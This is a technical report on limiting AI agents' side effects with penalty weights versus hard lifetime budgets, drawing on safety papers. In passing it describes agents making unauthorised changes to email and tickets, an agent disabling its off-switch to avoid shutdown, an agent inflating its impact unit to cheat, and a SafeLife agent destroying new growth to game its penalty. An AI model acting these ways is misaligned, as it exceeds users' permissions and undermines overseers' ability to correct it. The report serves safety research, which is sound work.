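# Cumulative Budgets and Penalty Terms for Bounding an AI Agent's Side Effects

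## Side effects, costs, penalties and budgets

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task by taking actions, such as editing files, sending messages or steering a robot. It may also make changes that the task does not call for. AI safety researchers call these changes side effects and have proposed several ways to limit them. A designer can subtract a penalty from the agent's score for every unit of side effect, or set a budget, a total that the agent must not exceed however long it runs. A designer can also state a limit and let an algorithm work out how large a penalty will keep the agent within it. Each method first requires a numerical measure of side effects.

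### Why small harms matter in a long deployment

The standard example of a side effect comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). A robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the reward covers only the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over, because an objective that covers only a small part of a large environment gives the agent no reason to preserve the rest. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but a real room holds too many such things (sockets, walls, other people's belongings) to list them all.

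An agent that works for months can do harm that nobody would notice or object to on any single day. Such agents are already in use. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) is a guide to agents that run indefinitely across many sessions and decide for themselves when to act. Suppose one of them leaves a single stray record in a customer database each day. A reviewer who checks each day's work will approve it every time, and the stray records will accumulate. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues more generally that individually acceptable AI outputs and actions can add up to severe harm through repetition and feedback. It is a position paper that argues from an analogy and does not measure the effect.

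*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often agents overstep on single tasks. It gave 11 language models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and checked every change the models made against a list of what the user had authorised. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a customer about an outage, and the agent also adds a comment to a linked internal ticket. Of all 2,211 runs, 15.2% contained at least one unauthorised change. So did 12.8% of the runs that achieved what the user wanted, which an ordinary test would have marked as successes. Each task was built around a trap, so these rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary office work. They also count breaches of permission whether or not any harm followed. Leaving out the deliberately ambiguous requests lowers the figure for successful runs to 4.1%. An agent that kept up that lower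 rate over 1,000 jobs would still overstep in about 40 of them.

Training on task success does little to correct this. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent can finish a long task while taking unnecessary risks, and that the usual success measures will not penalise those risks. Any resulting harm may come late and be hard to trace to one action.

### Side effects and resource use

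Agents also use up computing time, money and calls to outside services. Designers often limit this resource use with the same mathematics they apply to side effects, and the two are easy to confuse.

An agent's resource use is easy to measure. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) count the agent's turns, its tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) or its calls to outside programs. After every turn, they subtract the amount used from the remaining budget and tell the agent how much is left. Spending is just as easy to measure. The median daily spend on coding agents among OpenAI's researchers reached $2,400 in October 2026, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, and anyone with access to the bills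 could check that figure.

Side effects, unlike resource use, have no ready-made measure. On the podcast AXRP, DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna described a side effect as an impact on the environment that is unnecessary for achieving the agent's objective. Someone therefore has to judge what was necessary. Breaking eggs and breaking a vase are both irreversible, but an agent has to break eggs to make an omelette and doesn't have to break a vase to cross a room. Resource use rarely requires this judgment, because every job uses some resources and the only issue is how much.

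Side effects are also often harder to reverse than resource use. In the car example in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023), the fuel burned on each road is the cost, the tank's size is the budget, and a filling station counts as a negative cost. An agent can refill a tank, but it usually can't unsend an email or restore a reputation.

From here on, "cost" means the number recorded at each step for either side effects or resource use. The same formulas apply to both, but it is much harder to tell whether the number can be trusted for side effects than for tokens.

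### The decision process

Most of the theory uses the Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. At each step the agent is in some *state*, such as a particular arrangement of the robot, the box and the vase. It picks an *action*, such as a move to the left. The world then moves to a new state, which depends partly on chance, and the agent receives a *reward*, a number that measures how well the task is going. For example, the robot might get 1 when the box arrives and 0 at every other step. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes, and the agent aims to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. The *horizon* is the number of steps before the process ends.

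A state is Markov if it contains everything about the past that matters for the future. It can leave out how much damage the agent has already done if the total doesn't matter, but it must include the running total once there is a limit on it.

Some deployments have no fixed end, and the sum of rewards over an endless run can be infinite. The usual remedy is to multiply a reward k steps ahead by γ to the power k, where γ is a number below one called the *discount factor*. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its original value, and one 1,000 steps away for less than a hundredth of one percent. If the run has a definite end, designers can omit discounting, as Lamb and colleagues do.

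### Two formulas for cost

To bring side effects into this model, the designer adds a second number at each step, the cost. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), a standard reference for training agents under limits, defines a cost, like a reward, as a function that assigns a number to each step based on the state, the action and the next state. The reward measures how well the task is going, and the cost measures what the agent used up or disturbed along the way. Keeping them separate lets the owner see whether a poor score came from bad work or from damage.

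Write rₜ for the reward at step t and cₜ for the cost. There are two basic ways to put them to work. A designer who uses a penalty has the agent

maximise the expected sum of (rₜ − λcₜ),

where λ, the *penalty weight*, is a fixed price per unit of cost. If λ is 5, an action that costs 1 pays for itself only when it brings in more than 5 of extra reward, other things being equal. A designer who uses a budget has the agent

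maximise the expected sum of rₜ, subject to: the sum of cₜ over all steps ≤ B,

where B is the *lifetime budget*. In the penalty formula the designer picks the price of a unit of cost, and the total depends on what the agent finds worth buying. In the budget formula the designer picks the total and leaves the agent to find the best places to spend it. Amodei and colleagues had both in view in 2016, when they suggested giving an agent a preference for low-impact ways of reaching its goal, or else a limited "budget" of impact. A Markov decision process with limits of this second sort is a constrained Markov decision process, the model in which algorithms learn a price from a stated limit.

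"Total cost at most B" can mean two things when outcomes are random. An *expected budget* limits only the average total over possible runs, so a policy that incurs no cost in half its runs and 200 in the other half satisfies an expected budget of 100. An *anytime budget*, the subject of McMahan and Zhu's paper, requires the running total to stay at or below B at every moment with probability one, so the same policy violates an anytime budget of 100.

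### Turning a side effect into a number

For tokens, cₜ can be read from a meter, but someone has to design the measure for side effects, and the design depends on its purpose. Armstrong (2017), in *Low impact versus low side effects*, imagines an AI that sets out to cure cancer and warms Venus by one degree in the process. Most people would accept the warming in exchange for the cure, so it hardly matters if the aim is to avoid bad side effects. But it is a disaster if the aim is to keep the AI's overall influence small, since only an immensely powerful system could warm Venus.

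Two measures have shaped most of the later work. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, treat a side effect as a loss of options. They compare the state the agent has just produced with a baseline, the state that would have come about if the agent had done nothing at its last step. For every state s in the model they work out how easily an agent could get to s from each of the two. This reachability, R, is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if there is no way to get there, and in the discounted version it shrinks with each step the journey takes. *Relative reachability* is the average loss:

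d = (1/N) × the sum over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0),

where N is the number of states. Taking the maximum with zero throws away any gains. Suppose a toy world has ten states, all within reach and with no discounting, and the vase is whole in four of them. Breaking it puts those four out of reach for good, so d = 4/10 = 0.4. Nobody had to tell the agent that vases matter. Some damage arrives late, as when an agent sets a vase on a conveyor belt that will carry it over the edge, so the full version also compares what would happen next if the agent stood idle from each of the two states. The penalty then takes the familiar form of reward minus a weight times d, though Krakovna and colleagues write the weight as β.

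*Attainable utility preservation*, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces places the agent could get to with goals it could pursue. The designer supplies a set of extra reward functions that have nothing to do with the task. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could still collect under that function if it took action a in state s and did its best afterwards. The penalty compares this with doing nothing, written ∅:

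penalty(s, a) = the sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Turner and colleagues then divide by a scale, usually the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), so that the penalty does not depend on arbitrary units, and multiply by λ. Suppose there are two extra goals, worth 10 and 6 if the agent does nothing, and 7 and 8 if it acts. The changes add up to 3 + 2 = 5, and dividing by 10 + 6 = 16 gives about 0.31 before multiplying by λ. The absolute value makes the 2 count even though it is a gain. Turner and colleagues chose it because an agent that prevents its own shutdown becomes more able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. The extra goals need not be well chosen, since five randomly generated ones were enough to produce cautious behaviour in small grid-world tests.

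Both measures depend on knowing what "doing nothing" means, which is clear in a grid world but, as Krakovna conceded on AXRP, much less clear in the real world. Researchers studying language-model agents in offices have mostly started from permissions instead. *Task Success Is Not Enough* defines side effects as the changes an agent made, excluding those the user authorised and a few bookkeeping changes. Counting these side effects would give a usable cost. Software can supply some of the information needed. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a common interface between models and tools that lets providers mark their tools as read-only or destructive, though the interface's specification treats these marks as hints rather than guarantees.

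### The maintenance agent

This report compares the methods using one example. A maintenance agent looks after the machinery in a building, doing one job a day for 1,000 days. It can do each job carefully or quickly. Careful work costs 0. Quick work costs 1, which represents slight, unrequested wear on the surrounding pipes that nobody would notice after one job. Quick work also brings an extra gain, such as hours saved, drawn independently each day from a uniform distribution between 0 and 10. The agent learns the day's gain before it chooses how to work. The owner will accept a total cost of 100 over the 1,000 days.

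Here the horizon is 1,000 steps, there is no discounting, and B = 100. The state each morning is the date and the gain on offer. It can also include the *remaining budget*, the lifetime budget minus the cost so far, which starts at 100 and falls by 1 with each quick job. Let gₜ be the gain on offer on day t, and let xₜ be 1 if the agent works quickly that day and 0 if it works carefully. The reward for a careful job is the same every day, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. Under a penalty, the agent maximises the expected sum of xₜ(gₜ − λ). Under a budget, it maximises the expected sum of xₜgₜ while keeping the sum of xₜ at or below 100.

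The example simplifies the problem for all the methods. The owner knows how many days the agent will work and how the gains are distributed, each quick job does exactly one unit of damage, and the agent cannot tamper with the count.

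## The case for a penalty weight

People often accept small harms when the return is good enough. A building's owner would usually put up with a little wear on a pipe to save a day's labour, but not to save five minutes. A penalty weight, λ, builds this trade-off into an agent's score.

### The maintenance agent at a price of 9

Suppose the owner of the maintenance agent sets λ at 9. The agent then maximises the expected sum of xₜ(gₜ − 9), so it works quickly only on days when the gain is above 9. Gains are spread evenly from 0 to 10, so this happens on average one day in ten. Over 1,000 days the expected damage is 100, the most the owner will accept. The gains on those days average 9.5, so the agent collects about 950 in extra gain. An agent that worked quickly for the first 100 days would do the same damage and collect about 500.

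No other rule that averages 100 quick jobs can beat 950. On any one day, the highest expected value of xₜ(gₜ − 9) under any policy is 0.05, because gₜ has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding 9 and does so by 0.5 on average. Over 1,000 days, that makes 50. Adding back the penalty for 100 quick jobs, 9 × 100 = 900, gives 950.

To do this, the agent only has to compare the day's gain with 9. It doesn't need to know the date or how many quick jobs it has already done. Ten copies in ten buildings therefore don't need a shared ledger, and a copy that loses its memory in a restart carries on as before. The agent also can't run out of allowance. If a fast repair on day 990 would save 500 hours, far more than the usual maximum of ten, the agent makes the repair. An agent that had already used up a fixed budget would have to work slowly and lose the 500-hour saving.

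The argument is strongest when the owner knows how much harm each unit of side effects does. Suppose each unit of wear on the pipes will eventually take nine hours to repair. Then the repair time justifies setting λ = 9, while nothing comparable justifies a budget of 100. The agent should cause more wear in a year with many valuable jobs than in a year with few. A fixed total would allow too little wear in the first year and too much in the second.

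The penalty weight, though, only loosely limits quick jobs to 100. Their number varies from run to run with a standard deviation of about 9.5, so nearly half of all runs end above 100. The average is on target only while the gains follow the distribution the owner assumed when choosing λ.

### Constrained and scaled rules

With a fixed penalty weight, a large enough reward will outweigh any amount of harm. The 500-hour repair is a harmless case, but a very capable agent might find a plan with an enormous reward and enormous side effects. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) addresses this by capping the reward. The AI's task score has a maximum that it can nearly reach without much difficulty, while the penalty for its impact on the world has no maximum, so success at the task can never outweigh unlimited impact.

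The obvious way to choose the weight is to start with one so heavy that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein thought this unsafe because an engineer might lower the weight a million times and see no change, and the next step might take the AI past the useful range into the dangerous one. They also worried that there might be no useful range, because even the news that an AI had done something could spread and change the future in ways that count as impact.

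TurnTrout (2020), in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, worked out when the procedure is safe. TurnTrout is the online name of Alex Turner, one of the researchers behind attainable utility preservation. The post imagines an agent that chooses among complete plans. Each plan has a utility, which measures how well it does the task, and an impact, which is its total cost. The agent could follow either of two rules:

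- The constrained rule: choose the plan with the highest utility among those with impact of at most R.
- The scaled rule: choose the plan with the highest value of utility − impact/R.

In the constrained rule, R limits the impact of a single plan. In the scaled rule, R sets the penalty weight, λ = 1/R, so a small R means a heavy penalty. Under both rules, the agent does as little as possible when R is tiny and ignores impact when R is huge. The rules differ in which plans the agent chooses at intermediate values of R.

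TurnTrout illustrates this with odd jobs, where the impact is the time they take. Mowing a lawn pays $20 for one hour, and a newspaper round pays $45 for four. Under the constrained rule, someone with four hours to spare takes the newspaper round, because it pays the most. Under the scaled rule, the choice depends on the three extra hours, which bring in $25, or about $8.33 an hour. Someone who values their time at $10 an hour should therefore only mow the lawn, even though the newspaper round averages $11.25 an hour. The scaled rule justifies a larger plan only if the extra reward outweighs the penalty on the extra impact. TurnTrout also proves that the return on extra impact gets worse as R rises, because the agent has already taken the best opportunities.

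That property is a large part of why TurnTrout prefers the scaled rule. As R rises, an agent under the constrained rule chooses every plan it would choose under the scaled rule, along with others that add a little utility and a lot of impact. So if raising R under the constrained rule leads the agent to a reasonable plan before any catastrophe, raising it under the scaled rule will too. Catastrophes also tend to occur at higher values of R under the scaled rule.

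Suppose a reasonable plan has utility 0.7 and impact 1, and a catastrophe has utility 1 and impact 10. Under the constrained rule, the agent adopts the reasonable plan at R = 1 and the catastrophe at R = 10. Under the scaled rule, the reasonable plan beats doing nothing once R exceeds 1/0.7, or about 1.4, and the catastrophe beats the reasonable plan only when R exceeds (10 − 1)/(1 − 0.7) = 30. The engineer can therefore raise R to about 21 times the smallest useful value before the agent chooses the catastrophe, compared with 10 times under the constrained rule.

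### The buffer theorem

TurnTrout's answer to the fear of a sudden jump is to ask how wide that safe stretch is. Suppose the agent settles on a reasonable plan by the time R reaches R₁, and no catastrophe can become its choice before R₂. TurnTrout calls the range α-buffered if R₂ is at least (1 + α) times R₁. When utility lies between 0 and 1, this condition guarantees it:

(smallest impact of a catastrophe ÷ largest impact of a reasonable plan) × (utility of the best reasonable plan − utility of the worst) ≥ 1 + α.

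In TurnTrout's example, every catastrophe has at least ten times the impact of a reasonable plan, and the best and worst reasonable plans differ in utility by 0.3. Ten times 0.3 is 3, so the range is 2-buffered.

Suppose reasonable plans have an impact of at most 1 and catastrophes at least 10. A catastrophe offers at most 1 more utility than doing nothing, and its penalty is at least 10/R, so it can't beat doing nothing until R passes 10. The best reasonable plan has a penalty of at most 1/R. Once R passes 3.3, that penalty is below 0.3, and the plan beats anything with less utility than the worst reasonable plan. So the agent behaves reasonably by R = 3.3 and can't choose a catastrophe until R passes 10.

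If the worst reasonable plan has a utility of 0.4, the guarantee improves. A catastrophe must then beat a plan that already scores at least 0.4, so it has at most 0.6 to gain, at the price of at least 9 more units of impact. It can't win until R passes 9/0.6 = 15, which is 4.5 times 3.3. (The post describes this as 4.5-buffering, but by its own definition the figure should be 3.5.)

TurnTrout advises starting with a small R, which makes the penalty heavy, and raising it slowly. The buffer is a ratio, so the starting point matters, and R = 1 may already be too high, depending on the units. TurnTrout suggests starting with R equal to the impact of making one paperclip and raising it by that amount each time. With the example's ratio of three, an engineer could double R at each step, because the first R large enough to allow the reasonable plans would still be too small to allow the catastrophes.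 This answers Armstrong and Levinstein's worry about the million-and-first step, provided the gap in impact exists. TurnTrout accepts that people would have to argue for the gap informally, but thinks this is better than hoping that the penalty is severe enough.

Donald Hobson, a reader, objected that an AI might find a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, probably one that involves taking over the universe, and that a constraint would rule out this plan but a scaling factor would not. TurnTrout replied that utility lies between 0 and 1, so the case can't arise, and that an agent which meets the theorem's condition is safe. TurnTrout also mentioned theoretical reasons to avoid constraints, besides the computational ones, without explaining them, but acknowledged that the buffer condition is simpler for a constraint, where the first catastrophe only needs 1 + α times the impact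 of the first reasonable plan.

The reply is sound for a single plan with a bounded score. No plan with an impact above R can then beat doing nothing, so the penalty weight also sets a ceiling on impact. For an agent that earns reward every day, that ceiling is too high to be useful. The maintenance agent could in principle collect 10,000 over its 1,000 days, which at a penalty weight of 9 would offset the penalties for 1,111 quick jobs, more than one a day.

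That example also lacks the theorem's gap between acceptable and disastrous values of λ, where an engineer could safely stop. For any λ between 0 and 10, the agent's expected cost is 100 × (10 − λ), so it rises steadily as λ falls, from 100 at λ = 9 to 200 at λ = 8 and 1,000 at λ = 0. The buffer theorem is much less useful for an agent that does a thousand slightly bad things than for one that might do a single terrible thing.

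### What a fixed weight did in SafeLife

These arguments assume that the agent finds the best policy for whatever weight the designer sets. Trained agents often don't, and *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) provided some of the early evidence. SafeLife is a grid world based on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules make patterns of cells grow, die and spread. The agent earns points for removing red patterns or building new ones in marked squares, and then goes to an exit. Fragile green patterns lie in the way, and the task reward doesn't penalize the agent for damaging them.

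Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with several values of λ. An agent lost λ in reward for each cell that changed from its starting state, whether or not the agent caused the change, and got λ back when the cell returned to that state. They tested the agents on 100 fixed levels, ten times each, with a better measure of side effects, which compared the final board with how the board would have developed without the agent. These are their results for the removal task. The figures are fractions of the maximum for each level. Spawners are cells that keep producing new yellow growth at random.

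| λ | Performance, still boards | Green damage, still boards | Performance, boards with spawners | Green damage, boards with spawners | Yellow damage, boards with spawners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

On still boards, a penalty weight of 1.0 cut the damage to green patterns by about 30% with a small loss of performance. Wainwright and Eckersley thought this weight was the best compromise, though they still rated the agents' safety as quite poor. At 1.5, the agents did much less of the task and took 566 steps on average, up from 69 with no penalty. With the larger weights, they tended towards doing nothing.

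Results were much worse on boards with spawners. A weight of 0.5 raised the damage to yellow patterns from 0.09, about the level measured when nobody touches them, to 0.91. The spawners kept changing the board by themselves, and the penalty counted every change against the agent. The agent learned to destroy the new growth because that brought the board closer to its starting state. Wainwright and Eckersley had chosen the starting-state comparison because it was easy to calculate, and had not expected it to do well on changing boards. The problem was what the penalty counted, so a budget that counted the same thing would have had it too.

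In a third task, the agent only had to reach the exit. It succeeded 64% of the time without a penalty but 6.7% of the time with λ at just 0.1, and the penalty did not reduce the damage it did to green patterns on the way. These agents were small networks with no memory, and they often got stuck in loops even without a penalty, so their weakness probably explains part of the drop.

Researchers still run into the same kind of paralysis in much newer systems. *RLNVR* (2025) describes a language model trained with separate penalties for repetition, copying the prompt, empty answers and several other faults. Together, the penalties outweighed the positive reward, which was typically between 0.1 and 0.8. The model learned that any original answer risked several penalties at once, and it fell back on echoing familiar text, one of the faults the penalties were meant to prevent. The trainers cut the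 penalties by 60 to 75% to restore the balance, and they now recommend keeping the combined penalties below half of the typical reward.

A robotics experiment suggests a possible fix. *Autonomous Aerial Manipulation via Contextual Contrastive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a flying robot on a hooking task with a penalty for jerky movement, at weights of 0.02, 0.2 and 2.0. With a plain penalty, the robot learned the task only at 0.02, and even then its training became unstable towards the end. With a threshold built into the penalty, it learned at all three weights, including 2.0, which is more than three times the total weight of the hooking reward. The threshold made learning far less sensitive to the weight, but it added a second number that works something like a limit.

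### What it takes to find the right weight

The owner of the maintenance agent could work out λ = 9 on paper because they knew how the gains were distributed. Designers of real systems seldom know this, so they train an agent, measure its total cost, change the weight and train again.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, show how long it can take to find the right penalty weight, even on a small problem. They wanted a neural network that classified images of handwritten digits with at most 50% of its connections active, so they added a penalty on the fraction of active connections and tried different weights, which they call coefficients. A coefficient of 0.001 left 84.5% of the connections active, and a coefficient of 1 left 25.3%. They then kept halving the interval on a logarithmic scale, and got 68.1%, 54.2%, 39.0%, 46.9% and finally 50.5%, at a coefficient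 of 0.221. That was slightly over the limit but within their tolerance of one percentage point. The search took seven complete training runs. Each lasted about eight minutes, so it was quick here, but seven runs of a large model would be a serious expense.

Ramirez and colleagues give several reasons why a suitable coefficient is hard to find. A coefficient weighs one quantity against another, often in different units, so there is no obvious value to start from. Its effect is seldom proportional to its size, and a value that works for one task or network may fail on another. In a second experiment, they tried 20 coefficients, from zero to 100, on a simple classifier that had to give one category an average probability of at least 70%. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or below, and the six largest pushed it to about 75% or more. They admit that a finer search might well have found a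 suitable value in between. On some problems, though, no coefficient gives the required result.

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) found the same sensitivity in a larger study of simulated robots, *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10 on each of eight standard safety tasks, and the best weight differed greatly from task to task. Even with that many weights to choose from, the weight they selected for a cost limit of 10 gave an average cost of 11.4 on a button-pressing task and 3.9 on a circling task. The whole study, which also tested methods that adjust the weight automatically, took 2,480 training runs and about 57,000 core-hours.

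Training with several penalties makes the weights even harder to interpret. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) note that people who fine-tune large models commonly set the weights by hand and leave them fixed. Girgis and colleagues studied a popular training method that scores a group of answers to the same question, then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's spread. If the trainer adds the penalties to the reward before that division, raising one weight changes the spread, which changes how strongly every other term affects the model. A designer who raises the penalty for one fault may therefore unintentionally weaken or strengthen the penalty for another. The paper's method avoids much of this by standardising each term separately before combining them.

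None of this applies to an owner who knows that a unit of wear will take nine hours to repair. That owner can set the weight from the repair time and accept whatever total wear results. Designers need to search for a weight only when they want to reach a particular total.

### A price gives nobody a limit to check

Ramirez and colleagues' other objection, which would hold even if tuning took no effort, is that a penalty weight doesn't give an auditor a limit to check. If the owner promises that wear will not exceed 100, anyone who can count the quick jobs can check whether the owner kept the promise. When the owner promises only that λ is 9, an auditor can confirm the setting and measure the wear but has no agreed limit to compare it with.

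A penalty weight is also easier to relax without anyone noticing. Lowering λ from 9 to 8 has the same effect on the maintenance agent as raising its limit from 100 to 200, but it looks like routine tuning, while raising the limit is plainly a decision to allow twice as much damage. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a language model that is supposed to produce no unsafe responses. Training with a fixed penalty may leave it producing a few in return for a modest gain in helpfulness, without anyone having openly agreed to that trade-off.

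They limit the objection to non-negotiable requirements. Where a quantity is a soft preference, or a rough proxy with no clear threshold, they accept that a penalty may be the better choice, because a hard limit can draw a sharper line than the problem warrants. This covers many ordinary side effects, such as scuffs on a corridor wall, where the hundred-and-first is no different in kind from the hundredth. They also accept that moderate tuning often produces a serviceable result.

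Whether a penalty weight suits the maintenance agent depends on where the figure of 100 came from. If it was the owner's rough idea of tolerable wear, a weight of 9 works well, and a run that ends at 108 in exchange for some very valuable jobs is acceptable. If an engineer calculated that the pipes will start to burst soon after 100 units of wear, the same weight puts nearly half of all runs past that point.

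## The case for a hard lifetime budget

If the pipes start to burst soon after 100 units of wear, the owner needs a limit on the total, and a lifetime budget of 100 sets one directly. The owner only has to know how much wear the building can take, not what a unit of wear is worth in hours. The budget also holds in every run, however much the agent could gain by exceeding it. If valuable jobs turn out to be twice as common as the owner expected, an agent with a fixed penalty weight will cause more wear, while an agent with a budget will still stop at 100.

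A hard budget also gives an auditor a limit to check, as Ramirez and colleagues argued. If the limit is 100 quick jobs, a maintenance log with 101 proves a breach. Under an expected budget of 100, the same log doesn't prove a breach, because some runs will end above the average, and an auditor would need many runs to tell whether the policy kept to its limit. A log with 95 quick jobs doesn't prove that the next run will also stay within the hard budget, but that depends on a single rule that stops quick work once the count reaches 100, and an inspector can look for that rule in the software.

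### Turner's impact budget

Alex Turner proposed a budget for side effects in 2018, in the first version of attainable utility preservation. The measure was much like the 2019 version, except that its extra goals were all computable utility functions, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. Nobody could run that calculation, so Turner tested the idea in small grid worlds with a handful of goals.

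Raw penalties have no natural scale, so Turner defined one using a device that makes a single paperclip whenever the agent sends it a signal. The penalty for sending the signal is the *impact unit*. An agent could cheat by making the unit larger, since that would make all other penalties look small. To prevent this, Turner adds a prohibitive penalty to any action the agent expects to raise the unit, and suggests using the smallest non-zero unit measured so far.

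The budget is a whole number N, the number of paperclips' worth of impact that the agent may have. A plan's score is

utility of the plan − the sum over its actions of penalty ÷ (N × impact unit).

This is the scaled rule described earlier, with R equal to N impact units. Utility is at most 1, so a plan whose scaled penalties total more than 1 scores below 0, which is worse than doing nothing.

In one of Turner's examples, an agent can disable its off-switch and is 95% sure that a human is about to press it. The agent can reach any of the three goals on its list if it is running and none if it is off. Disabling the switch therefore changes its ability to reach each goal from 0 to 1 in 95% of cases, for a penalty of 0.95. With N = 1 and an impact unit of 0.5, the scaled penalty is 1.9, so the agent lets the human shut it down.

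This formula counts only future actions, so it doesn't limit the total penalty an agent can accumulate by replanning. Suppose that pressing a button has an even chance of completing the task, and that each press carries a scaled penalty of 0.1. One press is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so the agent presses. If the press fails, the agent plans again from the new situation, where a press is still worth 0.4. If the presses kept failing, the agent would keep pressing forever. Turner's solution is to include past penalties. Any plan that involves acting is penalized for everything the agent has already done, and only a plan of doing nothing from now on is exempt. After ten failed presses the past penalties total 1, the most any outcome could be worth, so an eleventh press can't beat doing nothing. The agent will in fact give up sooner, because the next press might fail too.

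The account resets to zero at the end of each *epoch*, a period that Turner wanted to be far longer than the agent's plans, such as 100 years. An agent that works for less than one epoch therefore has a lifetime budget. If it works for longer, it gets a new budget at each reset and might delay its damage until then.

Turner advised starting with a small N and raising it slowly, the same advice later given for R. Nobody can tell in advance which new plans will become possible at N + 1, so the engineers should stop raising N as soon as the agent is useful. Turner accepted a reader's objection that this invites greedy people to keep raising it, but knew of no reliable way to find the right level automatically without building in human values.

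The limit depends on the agent's own estimates, because the agent calculates each penalty with its own model of the world. An auditor who totaled the penalties would therefore be adding up the agent's predictions.

The single number N also sets both the penalty for each unit of impact and the limit on total impact, whereas a constraint sets only the limit. Using one number for both is a poor fit for an agent that earns many small rewards. For the maintenance agent, a utility of 1 would correspond to its maximum gain of 10,000 hours. If one quick job is the impact unit and N is 100, each quick job carries a penalty of 100 hours. No job saves more than ten hours, so the agent never works quickly. Lowering the penalty to 9 hours would raise the limit to the 1,111 quick jobs calculated earlier.

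### A limit at every moment

The anytime constraint of McMahan and Zhu sets only the total. Written out, it requires that

Probability(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ ≤ B for every step k from 1 to H) = 1,

where H is the horizon. If costs are never negative, the running total can't fall, so it is enough to check it at the end. The words "for every step" matter when some actions reduce the total, as refuelling does. A car that will pass a filling station in 50 miles still stops if its tank is empty now.

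To keep to such a limit, an agent needs to know how much it has already used. Suppose an agent works for two days with a budget of 1 unit of damage. Its first job does 1 unit of damage half the time, which the agent can't influence. On the second day it can do a quick job that does 1 unit of damage and saves X hours. An agent that knows what happened on the first day will work quickly only if there was no damage, and will save X/2 hours on average. An agent that doesn't know must either never work quickly, which saves no time, or exceed the budget in half of all runs. X can be as large as we like, so the loss from not knowing has no upper limit. McMahan and Zhu prove the general result and show that it holds even with a single state, two actions and two steps.

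The same problem arises when nothing is random. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min et al., 2021) describes an agent that can go left, which earns a reward and does one unit of damage, or right, which ends the run. With a damage budget of Δ, the best policy is to go left Δ times and then right. An agent that sees only its current state can't tell how many times it has gone left, so its only safe policy is to go right immediately, which earns the least. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers et al., 2022) describes a robot with two routes through a hazardous area. Each route is within the budget, but the routes cross, and a robot that switches at the crossing will exceed the budget, so it has to know which way it came.

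If the maintenance agent knows the date and the day's gain but not how many quick jobs it has done, it must choose in advance at most 100 dates on which it might work quickly, and work carefully on all the others. With more than 100 such dates, there would be some chance, however small, that it worked quickly on all of them and broke the budget. The average gain on any date is 5 hours, so it can expect to gain at most 500 hours, the same as if it worked quickly on the first 100 days and carefully after that.

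### Putting the running total into the state

The remedy is state augmentation, which means including the running total in what the agent observes. McMahan and Zhu show that this turns the budget problem into an ordinary Markov decision process with no constraint at all. The construction goes forward in time:

1. The agent starts with its initial state and a total of 0.
2. At each step, it may take only those actions that have no chance of pushing the total above B.
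3. Each possible result of a permitted action gives a new pair, made up of the next state and the new total.
4. Repeating this up to the horizon produces every pair that a cautious agent could reach.

Any standard planning or learning method can then find the best policy over these pairs. Some pairs may be traps, where the total is still within the budget but every available action might break it. The planner avoids traps by giving them a value of minus infinity. There are no traps if an action that adds nothing to the total is always available. McMahan and Zhu also prove that the best policy never needs to choose actions at random, whereas under an expected budget it often does.

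For the maintenance agent, the running total can take only 101 values, from 0 to 100. Let V(t, k) be the most extra gain the agent can expect with t days and k units of budget left. Each morning it sees the gain g and either takes it, which leaves k − 1 units, or passes it up:

V(t, k) = the expected value of max(g + V(t − 1, k − 1), V(t − 1, k)).

V is 0 when no days or no budget remain. The agent should work quickly when g is greater than V(t − 1, k) − V(t − 1, k − 1), the value of saving one more unit of budget for later. So the agent does weigh each gain against a threshold, but the threshold changes with the remaining budget.

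A simple approximation is to work quickly when the gain is above 10 × (1 − k/t), where k is the number of units left and t is the number of days left. On the first day this gives a threshold of 9, the same as the penalty weight. With 500 days left, the threshold falls to 8.8 if 60 units remain, so the agent accepts smaller gains, and rises to 9.2 if only 40 remain. If the number of days left equals the number of units left, the threshold drops to 0 and the agent works quickly every remaining day. The agent therefore ends every run with exactly 100 quick jobs, and it collects about 947 hours on average.

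The fixed penalty weight of 9 averaged 950 hours, so the guarantee means losing about three hours over nearly three years. Even an agent that knew all 1,000 gains in advance and picked the best 100 would average just under 950 hours.

### Training agents with a remaining budget

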